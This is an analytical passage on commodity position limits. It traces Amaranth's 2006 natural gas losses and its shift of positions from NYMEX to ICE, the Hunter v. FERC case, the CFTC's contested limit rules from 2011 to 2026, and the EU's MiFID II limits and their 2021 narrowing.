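On August 8 NYMEX told Amaranth that its share of the September contract was too large and that the exchange was generally comfortable with about a third. Amaranth complied by buying back September contracts, but it also sold October ones. Between August 7 and 9 its September short position on NYMEX fell from about 54,000 contracts to 24,000, while its October short position rose from 48,000 to 73,000. NYMEX called the October share "unacceptable" and told the fund to cut that too, and by August 11 the exchange was satisfied.

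Meanwhile Amaranth was rebuilding the position on ICE, where large firms electronically traded natural gas swaps that settled in cash at NYMEX's final price. A 2000 law exempted such markets from most of the CFTC's regulation, so ICE had neither position limits nor accountability levels. Brian Hunter, Amaranth's lead gas trader, had written in an April message that it was "nice" that ICE had no limits at expiration.

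The order moved Amaranth's position off NYMEX, but the position as a whole grew. At the end of July the fund was short about 60,000 September contracts and 42,000 October contracts across both exchanges. On August 21, ten days after NYMEX said it was comfortable, the fund was short 56,000 September contracts and 113,000 October contracts. On August 28 it sold another 37,000 September contracts on ICE's electronic market.

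The September contract expired on August 29. NYMEX asked Amaranth, the largest seller, not to trade heavily in the last half hour, when the exchange calculates the final price, and the fund stopped at about 1:15 p.m. Centaurus, a hedge fund that had taken the opposite side all day and was the largest buyer, kept buying. In the last hour the price rose by about 60 cents, nearly 10 percent. Amaranth complained to NYMEX the next day that somebody had manipulated the price. The subcommittee agreed that the spike was artificial, but thought the same complaint applied to Amaranth's own selling that morning.

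### September

The loss set off margin calls. Amaranth's required deposits rose by $944 million on August 30 and passed $3 billion by September 8, which left no money to support its positions by buying more. The spread between the March and April contracts fell from $2.49 on August 25 to $2.05 by September 1 and $1.15 by September 15. That weekend Hunter offered some of the positions to John Arnold, the head of Centaurus, who bid between 45 and 60 cents for the March/April spread, but Hunter refused. On September 20 Amaranth sold its energy positions to JPMorgan Chase, the bank that cleared its trades, and to Citadel, another hedge fund. The spread was 58 cents a day later.

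The subcommittee put the loss on gas at more than $2 billion between late August and mid-September. *A Review of the U.S. Senate Report on the Amaranth Debacle* (Till, 2007) puts the fund's loss at about 65 percent of $9.2 billion, or roughly $6 billion, in little more than a week. The larger figure is more plausible given the size of the fund's positions. At the end of July, Amaranth was long 59,000 March 2007 contracts and short even more for April. A spread of that size would have lost $1.1 billion as the price gap between the two months fell from $2.49 to 58 cents, and the fund had similar bets on every winter to 2010.

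### Did one fund distort the price?

The Senate staff concluded that Amaranth's trading, rather than ordinary supply and demand, largely explained the unusual gaps between winter and summer prices in 2006. From January to April, the size of the fund's January position had a correlation of 0.93 with the January/November price gap. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a position and a price that both rise steadily will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

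The staff added that because Amaranth held more than half of the long January contracts, it must have pushed up the price more than all other buyers combined. This doesn't follow, since open interest shows who holds the contracts, not how far the price had to move before somebody would sell them.

The evidence from particular days is stronger. On July 31 Amaranth bought nearly 26,000 March contracts on the two exchanges and sold about 24,000 for April. It accounted for almost 70 percent of the day's NYMEX trading in each month. The gap between March and April prices rose by 72 cents. Some real news supported a wider gap. A heat wave had caused the first summer withdrawal from storage in weekly records going back to 1994, and less gas in July can mean less gas in March. But the government had reported the withdrawal four days earlier. It left storage only about 72 billion cubic feet below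 where a normal week would have left it, while Amaranth's March purchases on July 31 covered about 260 billion.

Amaranth's failure to find buyers in May also suggests that the price gaps did not reflect a consensus, since only one trader seemed willing to pay those prices. Several traders told the staff that they thought the gaps were absurd but feared that the fund would push them wider. MotherRock, a $300 million hedge fund that bet against the March/April gap, could not meet its margin call after July 31 and soon closed.

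The collapse is more ambiguous. The subcommittee treated the fall in September as a return to normal, but its minority staff doubted this. They pointed out that the hurricane season was ending without a major storm and that forecasters expected a warm winter, so traders may have changed their expectations. A forced sale can also push a price below its proper level. Arnold told Hunter that the March/April gap was still at $1 only because of Amaranth's position. His forecast was almost exactly right, but he was a bidder with a reason to talk the price down.

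NYMEX and ICE defended the market on different grounds. Newsome cited NYMEX's own research, which found that hedge funds as a class did not cause volatility in natural gas and seemed to dampen it, but he conceded that Amaranth was a different matter. In *Testimony of Jeffrey C. Sprecher* (2007), ICE's chief executive claimed that the collapse had no significant effect on the price or supply of gas, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that shrank by three quarters. But he was right that the losses did not spread through the financial system and that nobody needed a bailout.

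Till, a researcher at EDHEC-Risk Institute, warns that correlation does not prove causation and cites a study by CFTC economists that found no link between managed funds' positions and natural gas prices in 2003 and 2004. She accepts, though, that a position as extreme as Amaranth's may be an exception. Her main complaints are about what the Senate staff left out. They did not mention that US gas production had peaked in 2001 while demand from power plants grew, which gave traders a reason to pay more for winter gas. They also did not examine the lenders that let the fund grow so large.

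Amaranth's own controls failed as well. It had a chief risk officer and twelve deputies, but it enlarged its bets even after learning in May that it could not sell them. JPMorgan Chase did not decide until August 23, when the fund's deposits were about $2 billion, that it needed to discuss the risk at a more senior level.

The cost to consumers is harder to establish. The Municipal Gas Authority of Georgia told the staff that it had locked in half of its winter gas before September, and that its customers paid $18 million more than they would have at later market prices. But any buyer who locks in a price loses when prices fall, and plentiful supply would have caused part of that loss even without Amaranth. Producers who sold winter gas at the high prices gained, but the staff did not report their gains.

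Amaranth very probably widened the gaps between winter and summer gas prices, and did so sharply on a few days. How much it widened them over the whole spring and summer is unknown.

### Would a hard cap have worked?

Amaranth would probably have moved to ICE sooner if NYMEX alone had imposed a hard cap. NYMEX's August order had the same effect as a cap on two contracts, and the fund replaced its positions in them on ICE within days. Prices on the two exchanges were virtually identical until the last half hour before a contract expired, and on many days ICE traded as much gas as NYMEX or more.

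A cap in February, when most of Amaranth's contracts were on NYMEX, would have made the bet more expensive to build, because moving contracts to ICE would have required more margin. Amaranth shifted positions from ICE to NYMEX in late May to reduce its margin. But the extra expense seems unlikely to have stopped a fund that routinely put up more than $1 billion in margin.

NYMEX adopted a stricter rule in February 2007. Traders who wanted to hold more than 1,000 contracts on the last day had to show the exchange all their positions tied to the contract's final price, including those held elsewhere. Over the next five expirations only two traders did so, and others cut their positions instead. Average trading in the final half hour fell to 14,048 contracts, 39 percent less than in the same months a year earlier. Newsome presumed the business had gone to unregulated markets, and warned that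 a thinner market could make the benchmark price more volatile. He had no data on where it went, and NYMEX wanted Congress to regulate its competitor. Some of the lost trading may also have been the heavy late trading the rule was meant to discourage.

ICE argued that its swaps did not need limits because nobody can demand delivery of gas under a contract that settles in cash. Sprecher pointed out that NYMEX's cash-settled gas contract had no hard limit either. Cash settlement prevents anyone from cornering the market with swaps alone, but a large holder still has a reason to push the reference price, which here was set on NYMEX.

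His stronger point was that NYMEX's rules already let it ask a trader above an accountability level about positions elsewhere, but it kept raising Amaranth's levels instead. Newsome confirmed that the exchange had this power and had looked at Amaranth's offsetting positions when it granted exemptions from the final limit. He nevertheless called the move to ICE "undetectable". The move was undetectable only in the reports NYMEX routinely received. When Amaranth's September position halved in two days, an obvious question was whether the fund had rebuilt it elsewhere.

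A single cap on combined positions across both exchanges would have been far more effective. With 12,000 January contracts instead of 80,000, Amaranth would have gained or lost $12 million for each ten-cent change in the gap, not $80 million, and it could not have bought 26,000 March contracts in a day. But gas producers sell more futures than gas users buy, so they depend on speculators to take the other side, and the market would have needed several new buyers to replace Amaranth. Enforcing the cap would also have required someone to add up each trader's positions on the two exchanges, and in 2006 no regulator had the authority to limit a trader's holdings on ICE. The minority staff warned that even with limits on both exchanges, large traders could move to private deals arranged by telephone.

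### The 2008 law and the case against Brian Hunter

Congress closed the gap between the exchanges in May 2008 through provisions in a farm bill enacted over the president's veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Reauthorization* recounts. The law introduced the "significant price discovery contract", a contract on an exempt electronic market that helps set the price for other contracts. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 5501-08* (2008), the agency could now demand reports on large traders in such contracts and require the market to adopt position limits or accountability levels.

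The CFTC first used the power on July 24, 2009, nearly three years after Amaranth's collapse. The CFTC's *Release Number 5683-09* (2009) states that the order covered ICE's Henry Financial LD1 natural gas contract. Hedgeweek's *CFTC reviews ICE Henry Financial fixed price contract* explains that the agency's position-limit rules apply to a contract once the agency issues such an order. A trader could no longer escape review by changing exchanges. But the law accepted accountability levels as an alternative to limits, so ICE could adopt the same tool that NYMEX had failed to use. Congress gave the CFTC wider powers over swaps in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act.

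Regulators also pursued Hunter for his trading on days when contracts expired. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *FERC Investigations in the Wake of D.C. Circuit's Hunter Ruling* (2013), he sold many futures during the period that sets the final price, allegedly to push it down, while holding swaps that gained if the price fell.

A trader might do this because the gain on swaps can exceed the loss on futures. Suppose the trader sells 3,000 futures at 10 cents below their proper price and so loses $3 million. If the selling lowers the final price by only 5 cents, and the trader is short 20,000 swaps, the swaps gain $10 million. Amaranth told NYMEX that it had sold its May contracts on April 26 to reduce its risk, after failing to sell winter gas at attractive prices.

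The CFTC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) both brought cases, as The Regulatory Review's *Which Federal Agency Can Police Futures Markets?* notes. FERC oversees the physical gas market and had gained new powers against manipulation in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In 2011 it found that Hunter had manipulated the physical market through his futures trades and fined him $30 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *D.C. Circuit Rejects FERC's Arguments in Brian Hunter Appeal* (2013).

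Hunter appealed, and the CFTC intervened on his side to defend its own jurisdiction, a move that Akin Gump's *Federal Court Rules FERC has no Authority to Police Natural Gas Futures* (2013) calls unusual. On March 15, 2013, in *Hunter v. FERC*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously that only the CFTC could police futures trading. Judge David Tatel wrote that nothing in the 2005 Act "clearly and manifestly" repealed that exclusive authority, as Jacobs and Northey (2013) report in *Court Rules for Hedge Funder in Challenge To FERC Futures Enforcement*. The court did not decide whether Hunter had manipulated the price. Its ruling left FERC unable to punish manipulation of futures even when the trades affect prices in the physical markets that it regulates.

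## The US federal limits after 2010: ten years of contested rules

When Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, nearly four years after Amaranth collapsed, federal position limits still covered only nine futures contracts, all on farm products. Exchanges alone decided how much oil, gas, gold or silver one trader could hold. Congress gave the CFTC 180 days to set limits for energy and metals and 270 days for farm products, but the energy and metals limits did not take effect until January 2022. For much of that time, the CFTC and its critics argued over whether Congress had required the new limits or only allowed them.

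### An order or a permission

Under the 1936 Act, the agency fixes the limits it "finds are necessary" to prevent the harm of excessive speculation. In 2010 Congress kept that sentence as paragraph (1) of the section on limits and added a second paragraph, in which it wrote that the CFTC "shall" establish limits for physical commodities, "as appropriate" and "in accordance with the standards set forth in paragraph (1)".

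Supporters of limits read this as an order. A 180-day deadline makes little sense if the agency may conclude that no limit is needed, and Congress called the limits "required" in several places. It also told the CFTC to study their effects within a year of imposing them. On this reading, "as appropriate" lets the agency choose only the size of each limit, and the "standards" in paragraph (1) are its rules for adding together accounts under common control.

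Opponents replied that the obvious standard in paragraph (1) is necessity, so the CFTC had to find that a limit was necessary before imposing it. The choice between the two readings mattered a great deal because the evidence that limits prevent price swings was thin. If the statute required limits, the CFTC had to justify only their level, not the decision to impose them.

### The 2011 rule

The CFTC read the Dodd-Frank Act as requiring position limits and adopted a rule by 3 votes to 2 on October 18, 2011. It covered futures, options and swaps on 28 physical commodities. In the spot month, the cap was a quarter of deliverable supply. Outside the spot month, the cap for newly covered commodities was 10 percent of the first 25,000 contracts of open interest and 2.5 percent of the rest. In a natural gas market with an open interest of 1 million contracts, this formula gives a cap of 26,875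 contracts, about a third of Amaranth's July 2006 position in the January contract.

Michael Dunn cast the deciding vote for the rule because he believed the law required it, although he doubted that limits would do any good. He said that nobody had given the agency reliable economic analysis showing either that excessive speculation was affecting its markets or that limits would prevent it. Earlier that year he had feared that limits were at best "a cure for a disease that does not exist".

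Jill Sommers, who voted against the rule, predicted that it would hurt hedgers most and might raise the cost of food and energy. Scott O'Malia, the other dissenter, thought the agency did have a choice and had not done the analysis it needed to make one. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounted these disagreements at length in its 2012 judgment on the rule, *International Swaps and Derivatives Association v. United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission*.

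### ISDA v. CFTC

Two trade associations, ISDA and SIFMA, sued to stop the rule. ISDA represents firms that deal in private derivatives, and SIFMA represents securities firms, banks and asset managers. Judge Robert Wilkins ruled for the associations on September 28, 2012, before the limits took effect.

US courts at that time used a two-step test to review an agency's reading of a statute. If the text had one clear meaning, everyone had to follow it. If the text was ambiguous, the court accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, provided the agency had recognized the ambiguity and used its own judgment to resolve it.

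Wilkins found that paragraph (1) clearly requires a finding of necessity. The agency and its predecessors had made such findings for 45 years, starting with the grain order of 1938. The CFTC argued that it had abandoned the practice in its 1981 rule, after the silver crisis, and that Congress had accepted the change by amending the Act a year later without objecting. Wilkins answered that the 1981 rule did not interpret the Act as allowing limits without such findings, so Congress could not have approved that interpretation. He also noted that the CFTC had since let exchanges replace limits with accountability levels, which implied that it did not consider limits necessary in every market.

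Judge Wilkins found the 2010 paragraph ambiguous. The "standards" might be the necessity test, the rules for adding up accounts, both or neither. "As appropriate" might qualify the duty to set limits or only the size of the limits. Nineteen senators, and House Democrats who had negotiated the final bill, told the court that they had meant the limits to be mandatory. He was not persuaded, partly because nobody could explain from the legislative record why Congress had added the reference to paragraph (1).

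The CFTC had insisted throughout that the text was clear, so it had not used its judgment to resolve the ambiguity, and Wilkins could not defer to it. He struck down the rule and sent the matter back to the CFTC without choosing between the two readings. He left open the possibility that the CFTC could impose limits without finding them necessary if it explained why. He did not decide whether limits work.

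The senators' account of their purpose is believable, since a short deadline suits an order better than a request for research. But a legislature that wants to remove a test does not normally refer the agency to the paragraph that contains it. The judgment also undercut the 2011 vote, because Dunn would presumably have opposed the rule if he had thought he had a choice.

### Three proposals without a rule

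The CFTC appealed but dropped the case in the autumn of 2013. On November 5 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to propose new limits for 28 commodities, as reported in Energy Risk's *CFTC proposes 'unassailable' position limits rule*. This time the agency argued that Congress had ordered limits, and that limits were necessary even if Congress had not ordered them. To support the second argument, it cited the Hunts' positions in silver and Amaranth's in natural gas.

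Both cases are good examples of the harm one trader can do, but two in 30 years provide little evidence about the wheat or copper markets. The agency acknowledged "a demonstrable lack of consensus" in academic studies.

In June 2016 the CFTC proposed changes to the exemptions, and in December it proposed the full set of rules again, for 25 commodities. It adopted neither proposal. In early 2020 it withdrew all its proposals since 2013 and published a new one, which received about 75 comment letters.

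### The finding of necessity

The commissioners adopted the final rule by 3 votes to 2 on October 15, 2020, and published it in January 2021. The majority now agreed with the plaintiffs who sued in 2011 that the CFTC must find a limit necessary before imposing it. The CFTC made that finding for 25 futures contracts for two linked reasons. Each contract is important to the market for the physical commodity, partly because it settles by physical delivery, and each commodity is important to the national economy. Outside the spot month, the CFTC found limits necessary only for the nine farm contracts that already had them.

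Quintenz's (2020) *Supporting Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz Regarding Position Limits for Derivatives* explained why the majority concentrated on the spot month. Futures prices have to meet cash prices at delivery, which is when a very large position can most easily disrupt this. He thought that outside the spot month, a federal cap on the new contracts would do more to drive away the speculators whom hedgers need.

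He also argued that limits cannot restrain a lasting rise in prices, citing palladium. Between 2014 and 2017 its exchange cut the spot-month limit in four steps from 650 contracts to 50, the lowest limit for any contract in the rule. The price then rose 76 percent in two years.

The example shows that a low cap does not keep a scarce metal cheap, but not how palladium would have traded without the cap. A shortage could explain both the low cap and the high price, because exchanges lower spot-month limits when deliverable supply shrinks. The example is also not evidence against using limits to prevent corners, which is the purpose that Quintenz accepted.

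The finding is weak because the agency's two reasons show only that a distorted price in these markets would do a lot of damage, not that large traders are likely to distort it or that a cap would stop them. The grain commission of 1938 at least stated that positions above its cap tended to move prices. The reasons also don't explain why oats need a federal cap all year while crude oil, which matters far more to the economy, needs one only in the spot month; the simplest explanation is that oats already had a cap.

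Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz dissented. Berkovitz had been the CFTC's general counsel when it defended the 2011 rule. Both thought the majority had retreated from what Congress asked for and left too much to the exchanges.

Under the rule, a trader whose hedge is not on the list of standard hedges can apply to the exchange for an exemption. If the exchange approves, the exemption also applies to the federal cap after ten business days unless the commissioners vote to block it. Their staff cannot block it, and the trader may exceed the cap during the ten days.

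The majority replied that exchanges know their markets and can act faster than the agency. Quintenz pointed out that the two main exchange groups concluded 32 enforcement cases over position limits in 2018 and 2019. Those cases show that exchanges punish traders who break a limit, but deciding whether a trader deserves an exemption is a different task, and NYMEX did it badly with Amaranth.

### The 25 contracts

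| Contracts | Spot month | Other months |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, oats, soybeans, soybean meal, soybean oil, cotton and three kinds of wheat | Federal cap | Federal cap |
| Live cattle, rice, cocoa, coffee, orange juice and two kinds of sugar | Federal cap | Exchange's limit or accountability level |
| Crude oil, heating oil, gasoline and natural gas | Federal cap | Exchange's limit or accountability level |
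| Gold, silver, copper, platinum and palladium | Federal cap | Exchange's limit or accountability level |

*From the CFTC's 2021 rule.*

The caps also cover futures and options whose prices depend on one of these 25 contracts, with some exceptions, such as contracts on a commodity index or on a monthly average price. Wherever a federal cap applies, exchanges must set their own limits at or below the federal level.

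Each spot-month cap is at most 25 percent of deliverable supply. The exchange supplies the estimate and the CFTC checks it. The estimates behind the old farm caps dated from 1999, and the new caps were higher largely because those estimates were updated. Some caps fall as expiry approaches. For crude oil, the cap is 6,000 contracts three business days before the last trading day, 5,000 a day later and 4,000 a day after that.

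The rule applies the spot-month cap separately to contracts settled by delivery and contracts settled in cash. Suppose a trader is long 10,000 crude oil contracts settled by delivery and short 6,000 settled in cash. The net position equals the last day's cap of 4,000, but sellers would still have to find oil for 10,000 contracts. Under the rule, the trader is over the cap by 6,000 delivery contracts and 2,000 cash-settled contracts.

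The 2021 rule differs most from the 2011 rule in its treatment of months other than the spot month. The 2011 rule would have capped Amaranth's winter gas position months before the contracts expired, but the 2021 rule leaves such positions to the exchange, which may again choose an accountability level. Unlike in 2006, the CFTC now also supervises ICE's gas contracts.

### The formula for the older farm contracts

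For the nine farm contracts, the cap outside the spot month is 10 percent of the first 50,000 contracts of open interest and 2.5 percent of everything above that. With an open interest of 400,000 contracts, the calculation is:

- 10 percent of 50,000 is 5,000.
- 2.5 percent of the remaining 350,000 is 8,750.
- The cap is 13,750 contracts, or 3.4 percent of open interest.

A trader's permitted share of the market shrinks as the market grows, from 10 percent at an open interest of 50,000 contracts toward 2.5 percent in very large markets. Corn's cap of 57,800 contracts corresponds to an open interest of about 2.2 million.

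The 2011 formula applied the 10 percent rate to only the first 25,000 contracts and would give a cap of 11,875 contracts in this example. Raising the threshold to 50,000 adds at most 1,875 contracts to any cap. For a market as large as corn, most of the increase came from using recent open interest, which had grown. Oats was the only one of the nine whose federal caps did not rise.

The rule exempts many spreads from these caps, even for speculators. Buying one delivery month and selling another, which was Amaranth's strategy, is among the exempt spreads. Traders still need an exemption from the exchange's own limit. ICE grants such exemptions for spreads between months but CME does not, according to *Little News is Good News* (2026), the slides from a webinar that FIA, the futures industry's trade association, held with officials from the CFTC and both exchanges.

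### Which swaps count

Congress told the CFTC to limit swaps that are "economically equivalent" to the capped futures, so that traders could not escape a cap by trading privately. The agency defined this narrowly, as swaps with the same material terms as the futures. A swap still counts if it differs only in size, clearing arrangements, or delivery date, provided the delivery dates are less than one day apart (two days for natural gas). A crude oil swap that delivers a full day earlier falls outside the cap.

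A definition this narrow makes evasion easy, since the two parties to a private swap can choose their own dates. But it also helps firms tell at any moment whether they are under the cap, which they need to know. Quintenz complained that earlier proposals had left them unsure. A loose definition could also allow evasion. Swaps that count toward the cap can offset futures outside the spot month, so a trader with too many futures could bring the total down with a swap that was only roughly similar.

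Even the narrow definition left a dispute over the many swaps that settle in cash at the price of a physically delivered futures contract. Quintenz said a swap had to be physically settled to be equivalent to such a contract, and most of the industry agreed. But these cash-settled swaps closely resemble cash-settled futures that follow the same price, and those futures are under the cap. In July 2022 the head of the CFTC's market oversight division told FIA informally that a swap matching a cash-settled futures contract of this kind would count toward the cap.

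FIA and ISDA asked the commissioners that December to rule that it did not. The commissioners never answered, so each firm has had to choose its own interpretation.

Exchanges do not yet have to enforce their own limits on swaps, because an exchange cannot see what a trader holds elsewhere. The CFTC promised to reconsider this after two years but had announced nothing further by March 2026.

### The conditional limit for natural gas

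For 24 of the 25 contracts, the spot-month cap applies to a trader's combined positions on all exchanges and in equivalent swaps. The exception is natural gas, where a trader may hold up to 2,000 physically delivered contracts, 2,000 cash-settled contracts on each of the three exchanges that list them, and 2,000 equivalent swaps, for a total of 10,000.

A trader who holds no physically settled contracts gets a much higher cap, called a conditional limit, of 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each of three exchanges plus 10,000 swaps. For a trader at the full 40,000, a one-cent change in the gas price is worth $4 million. The exchanges already had a similar rule, with a conditional limit of 5,000 contracts on each.

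The condition addresses the trade that regulators accused Brian Hunter of making, in which a trader accepts losses on physically delivered futures to make a larger gain on cash-settled swaps. But the condition applies only to contracts, so the trader may still buy and sell physical gas.

Amaranth's move from NYMEX to ICE makes separate caps for each exchange harder to justify, because a gas trader at the cap on NYMEX can still triple its cash-settled futures position by using the other two exchanges. Separate caps do at least prevent a trader from netting a long position on one exchange against a short one on another.

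In September 2024 the CFTC fined a trading firm $800,000 for repeatedly exceeding the federal cap on cash-settled gas contracts, although the firm had conditional exemptions from two exchanges. On the same day it fined a swap dealer $1.5 million for exceeding the 2,000-contract cap on ICE in the spring of 2023. In both cases, as in the Hunts' soybean case, the agency did not have to show that the trader had intended to break the limit.

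### Oil below zero

On April 20, 2020, less than two months after the CFTC published its new proposal, the May crude oil contract in New York settled at minus $37.63 a barrel, one day before it was due to expire. Anyone who still held a long position at expiry would have to collect oil at Cushing, Oklahoma, where little storage was free because the pandemic had cut demand for fuel. Holders without storage paid other traders to take their contracts.

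People who wrote to the CFTC about the proposal drew opposite lessons from this. Fuel dealers' associations blamed excessive speculation and highly leveraged traders. Better Markets blamed a combination of funds that track the oil price, automated trading, orders to trade at the day's settlement price, and the lack of meaningful limits. Two investment firms, AQR and Skylar Capital, argued that the market had needed more financial traders at the critical time, and that tight limits would keep them out. Some groups asked the agency to wait until it understood what had happened.

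The CFTC adopted the final rule without waiting for a full analysis of the event, which the rule does not explain. The agency said it had been examining the event closely and would propose changes to the limits if its findings supported them.

Waiting might have been wise for crude oil, because the episode exposed a gap in the formula. A cap of 25 percent of deliverable supply suits a corner, in which sellers cannot find enough oil. In April 2020 oil was plentiful, and the shortage was of storage for buyers. The cap applies to short positions as well as long ones, but its size depends on how much oil sellers can deliver, not on how much buyers can store. If a glut raises the estimate of deliverable supply, the formula permits a larger cap just when storage is running out. A cap on each trader would also do little if the buyers who lacked storage were numerous and small.

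### The limits in late 2026

The 2021 rule is still in force. The CFTC described it as the current regime in a routine May 2026 notice extending the rule's paperwork requirements. No court has struck it down. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A judge hearing a challenge now would therefore have to decide what Congress meant in 2010, the question that Wilkins sent back to the agency.

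The CFTC has meanwhile reduced the information it routinely receives about swaps. On July 17, 2026, it ended the daily position reports that clearing organizations, their members and swap dealers had filed for physical commodity swaps, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)* (2026). The agency can still demand records from a particular firm and now has a separate system that collects swap data, as Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC ends large trader reporting for commodity swaps* (2026) explains. But the old reports gave it positions directly, and it must now work out a trader's swap position from that data while firms still disagree about which swaps count toward the limits.

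## The European Union's limits: broad in 2018, narrow since 2021

In January 2018, when US federal limits still covered only nine farm contracts, the European Union capped almost every commodity derivative traded on its exchanges. The caps were part of MiFID II, the directive that governs European markets in shares, bonds and derivatives. They grew out of two summits of the G20 group of large economies, whose leaders promised better regulation of derivatives in 2009 and called for regulators to have formal powers over traders' positions in 2011. The EU avoided the argument that occupied the CFTC for ten years, because MiFID II required national regulators to set limits whether or not they thought a particular market needed one. The EU removed most of the limits four years later.

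### A cap on every contract

Each cap applied to the net position a person held at any time, with a corporate group counted as one holder. ESMA's *MiFID II review report on position limits and position management* (2019), a consultation paper from the EU's markets regulator, describes caps on contracts settled by delivery or in cash, freight contracts, contracts on indexes made up mostly of commodities, and private contracts equivalent to exchange-traded ones. The caps also covered listed securities whose value followed a commodity price. For small issues of these securities the cap was 2.5 million units, and some issuers began limiting issues to that size so that nobody could exceed the cap.

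Companies outside the financial sector could apply for an exemption for hedges, but banks and funds could not. EU financial law did not cover gas and power contracts that had to be physically delivered if they traded on an "organised trading facility", a platform more loosely structured than an exchange, so the limits did not apply to them.

National regulators calculated the caps with a common method, starting from a baseline and adjusting it to suit the market. The baseline depended on deliverable supply for the spot month and on open interest for the other months. ESMA then gave an opinion on each proposed cap, and had issued 43 opinions by the end of September 2019.

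### The default cap and young markets

New and thinly traded contracts normally had a standard cap of 2,500 lots (a lot is one contract) instead of an individual one. This applied if a contract's open interest was no more than 10,000 lots.

A cap of a quarter of the market can hold back a new contract, because new contracts usually start with a handful of large traders. Suppose an exchange launches a power future, and several utilities want to sell 6,000 lots to hedge their output. The utilities are exempt, but the only willing buyer is a bank that is not exempt and has to stop at 2,500 lots, so open interest stalls there. To outgrow the default cap, the contract needs more than 10,000 lots, and if no hedgers want to buy, that takes at least five buyers as large as the bank. Few traders want to be the second or third buyer in a market that is hard to exit.

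Exchanges and traders told ESMA that participants often had to cut their positions in new contracts, which reduced open interest and kept those contracts under the default cap for longer. They also said that some firms stopped offering to buy and sell in such contracts because they feared a breach. Even when a contract grew quickly, the default cap applied until the regulator calculated a new one.

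Most of these complaints came from businesses that wanted looser rules, and ESMA did not measure how many contracts failed because of the cap. But the mechanism is convincing. A market with four traders is inevitably concentrated, and few people depend on its price, so a squeeze there would do little harm outside it.

The caps also favored established exchanges. Because the cap outside the spot month rose with open interest, an exchange that launched a contract similar to one on the busiest market had to compete with a lower cap.

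### What ESMA found in 2019 and 2020

ESMA asked for evidence in May 2019 and received 26 responses. Most respondents thought position limits did little or nothing to prevent market abuse, which in EU law covers insider dealing as well as manipulation. A trader can spread false information or trade on inside information with a small position, and a large position is not evidence of wrongdoing.

ESMA largely agreed. A cap reduces what a manipulator can earn, but ESMA regarded this as an indirect effect. It concluded that limits on their own have little impact on market integrity, except against corners and squeezes, where they are valuable. It added that a corner is less likely if trading in the derivative is small compared with trading in the commodity itself.

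It also accepted that limits contribute most to orderly pricing and settlement in the spot month, when a dominant holder can restrict the supply available for delivery. But the regulators had made little use of spot-month limits. Only one lowered its caps on farm contracts as expiry approached, with a stricter limit for the last 12 days. Another relied on an exchange's own tighter limits.

In some markets the spot-month cap could not restrain anyone, because the method allowed no cap below 5 percent of deliverable supply. If 1 million lots could be delivered, the cap would be at least 50,000 lots, so in a contract with only 20,000 lots outstanding one trader could legally hold them all. That trader still could not corner the market, because sellers would have fifty times as much of the commodity available as they owed.

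Critics also said the limits had driven trading away. According to some respondents, one major exchange operator had moved a sizable number of contracts to its US affiliates shortly before the rules took effect. ESMA answered that trading volumes on EU venues rose between 2017 and 2018 in almost every class of commodity derivative, most of all in gas, power and emission allowances, though volumes in farm contracts fell slightly. Off-exchange trading in gas derivatives also grew, but exchange trading grew by a similar amount.

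These totals show that the caps did not cause a general collapse in trading, but volumes might have grown faster without them. Trading in emission allowances, which had no position limits, also rose, so something else was probably lifting volumes in 2018. Totals for a whole class mostly reflect its largest contracts, whereas the complaints were about the smallest.

ESMA (2020) completed its review the following April and recommended concentrating the limits on the most important contracts.

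### The 2021 change

EU legislators followed this advice in February 2021, in a package of measures to help the economy recover from the pandemic. The new rules applied from early 2022.

| | From January 2018 | From early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | All contracts capped | All contracts capped |
| Other commodities | All contracts capped | Only contracts with average open interest of at least 300,000 lots over a year |
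| Hedging exemption | Non-financial companies | Also financial firms within mainly commercial groups |
| Firms obliged to offer to buy and sell on a venue | No exemption | Exempt for positions that result from this duty |

*From ESMA and the European Commission.*

The last two changes dealt with problems that the default cap had exposed. An energy company that trades through a licensed financial subsidiary can now claim the hedging exemption. A bank like the one in the power example can claim the new exemption for market makers if it has agreed with the exchange to keep quoting prices.

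In March 2021, before the law took effect, ESMA told national regulators that it expected them not to prioritize action against holders of contracts that were about to lose their caps. It acknowledged in the same document, *Supervisory approach to position limits*, that it could not disapply EU law. This resembles the CFTC staff's promises not to enforce parts of the aggregation rules.

The threshold of 300,000 lots is simple to apply, but it is only a rough guide to the risk of a corner. It considers open interest alone, while a corner becomes possible when open interest is large compared with deliverable supply, as Pirrong's work shows and ESMA recognized in 2019. A metal or power contract with 200,000 lots outstanding and a small delivery point could be easier to corner than one with a million lots and plentiful supply, yet only the second has a cap. The better argument for the threshold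 is that distorted prices do more damage in large contracts, because companies use them as benchmarks. Farm products are capped at any size, which ESMA (2025) attributes to the specific nature of the commodity without further explanation.

Even for contracts without a cap, exchanges must monitor every commodity position, including hedges, and must have the power to order a trader to reduce one. They must also set accountability levels for contracts that can end in physical delivery. The EU now relies on the tool that NYMEX used with Amaranth for most non-farm contracts.

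### The Commission's review and the Dutch gas market

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its assessment in May 2026. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists just three non-farm contracts that are large enough to need a cap:

- Dutch gas, known as TTF after the trading hub where delivery takes place, on the exchanges ICE Endex and EEX.
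- German gas, on the same two exchanges.
- German baseload power, on EEX.

The Commission called the original regime overly restrictive and concluded that the current one works adequately. It found no strong evidence for tightening or loosening it. Most respondents to its 2025 consultation agreed, including regulators, although 67 of the 94 responses came from industry. Eurelectric, the power companies' association, warned in its *MiFID consultation response* (2025) against bringing back the "rigid system" of 2018 because it would complicate hedging.

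The Commission also cited data on Dutch gas, the benchmark for European gas prices. The ten largest holders had about 50 percent of all long positions in July 2022, and the share of the ten largest had fallen to about 35 percent by the end of 2024. Daily position reports showed that some traders came close to the cap at times, but their positions always fell before exceeding it. The Commission concluded that the limits work and are "set at appropriate levels."

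The existence of a cap on Dutch gas cannot explain the change between July 2022 and the end of 2024, because a cap was in place on both dates. The Commission does not report that regulators tightened it, and the exemptions had widened at the start of 2022.

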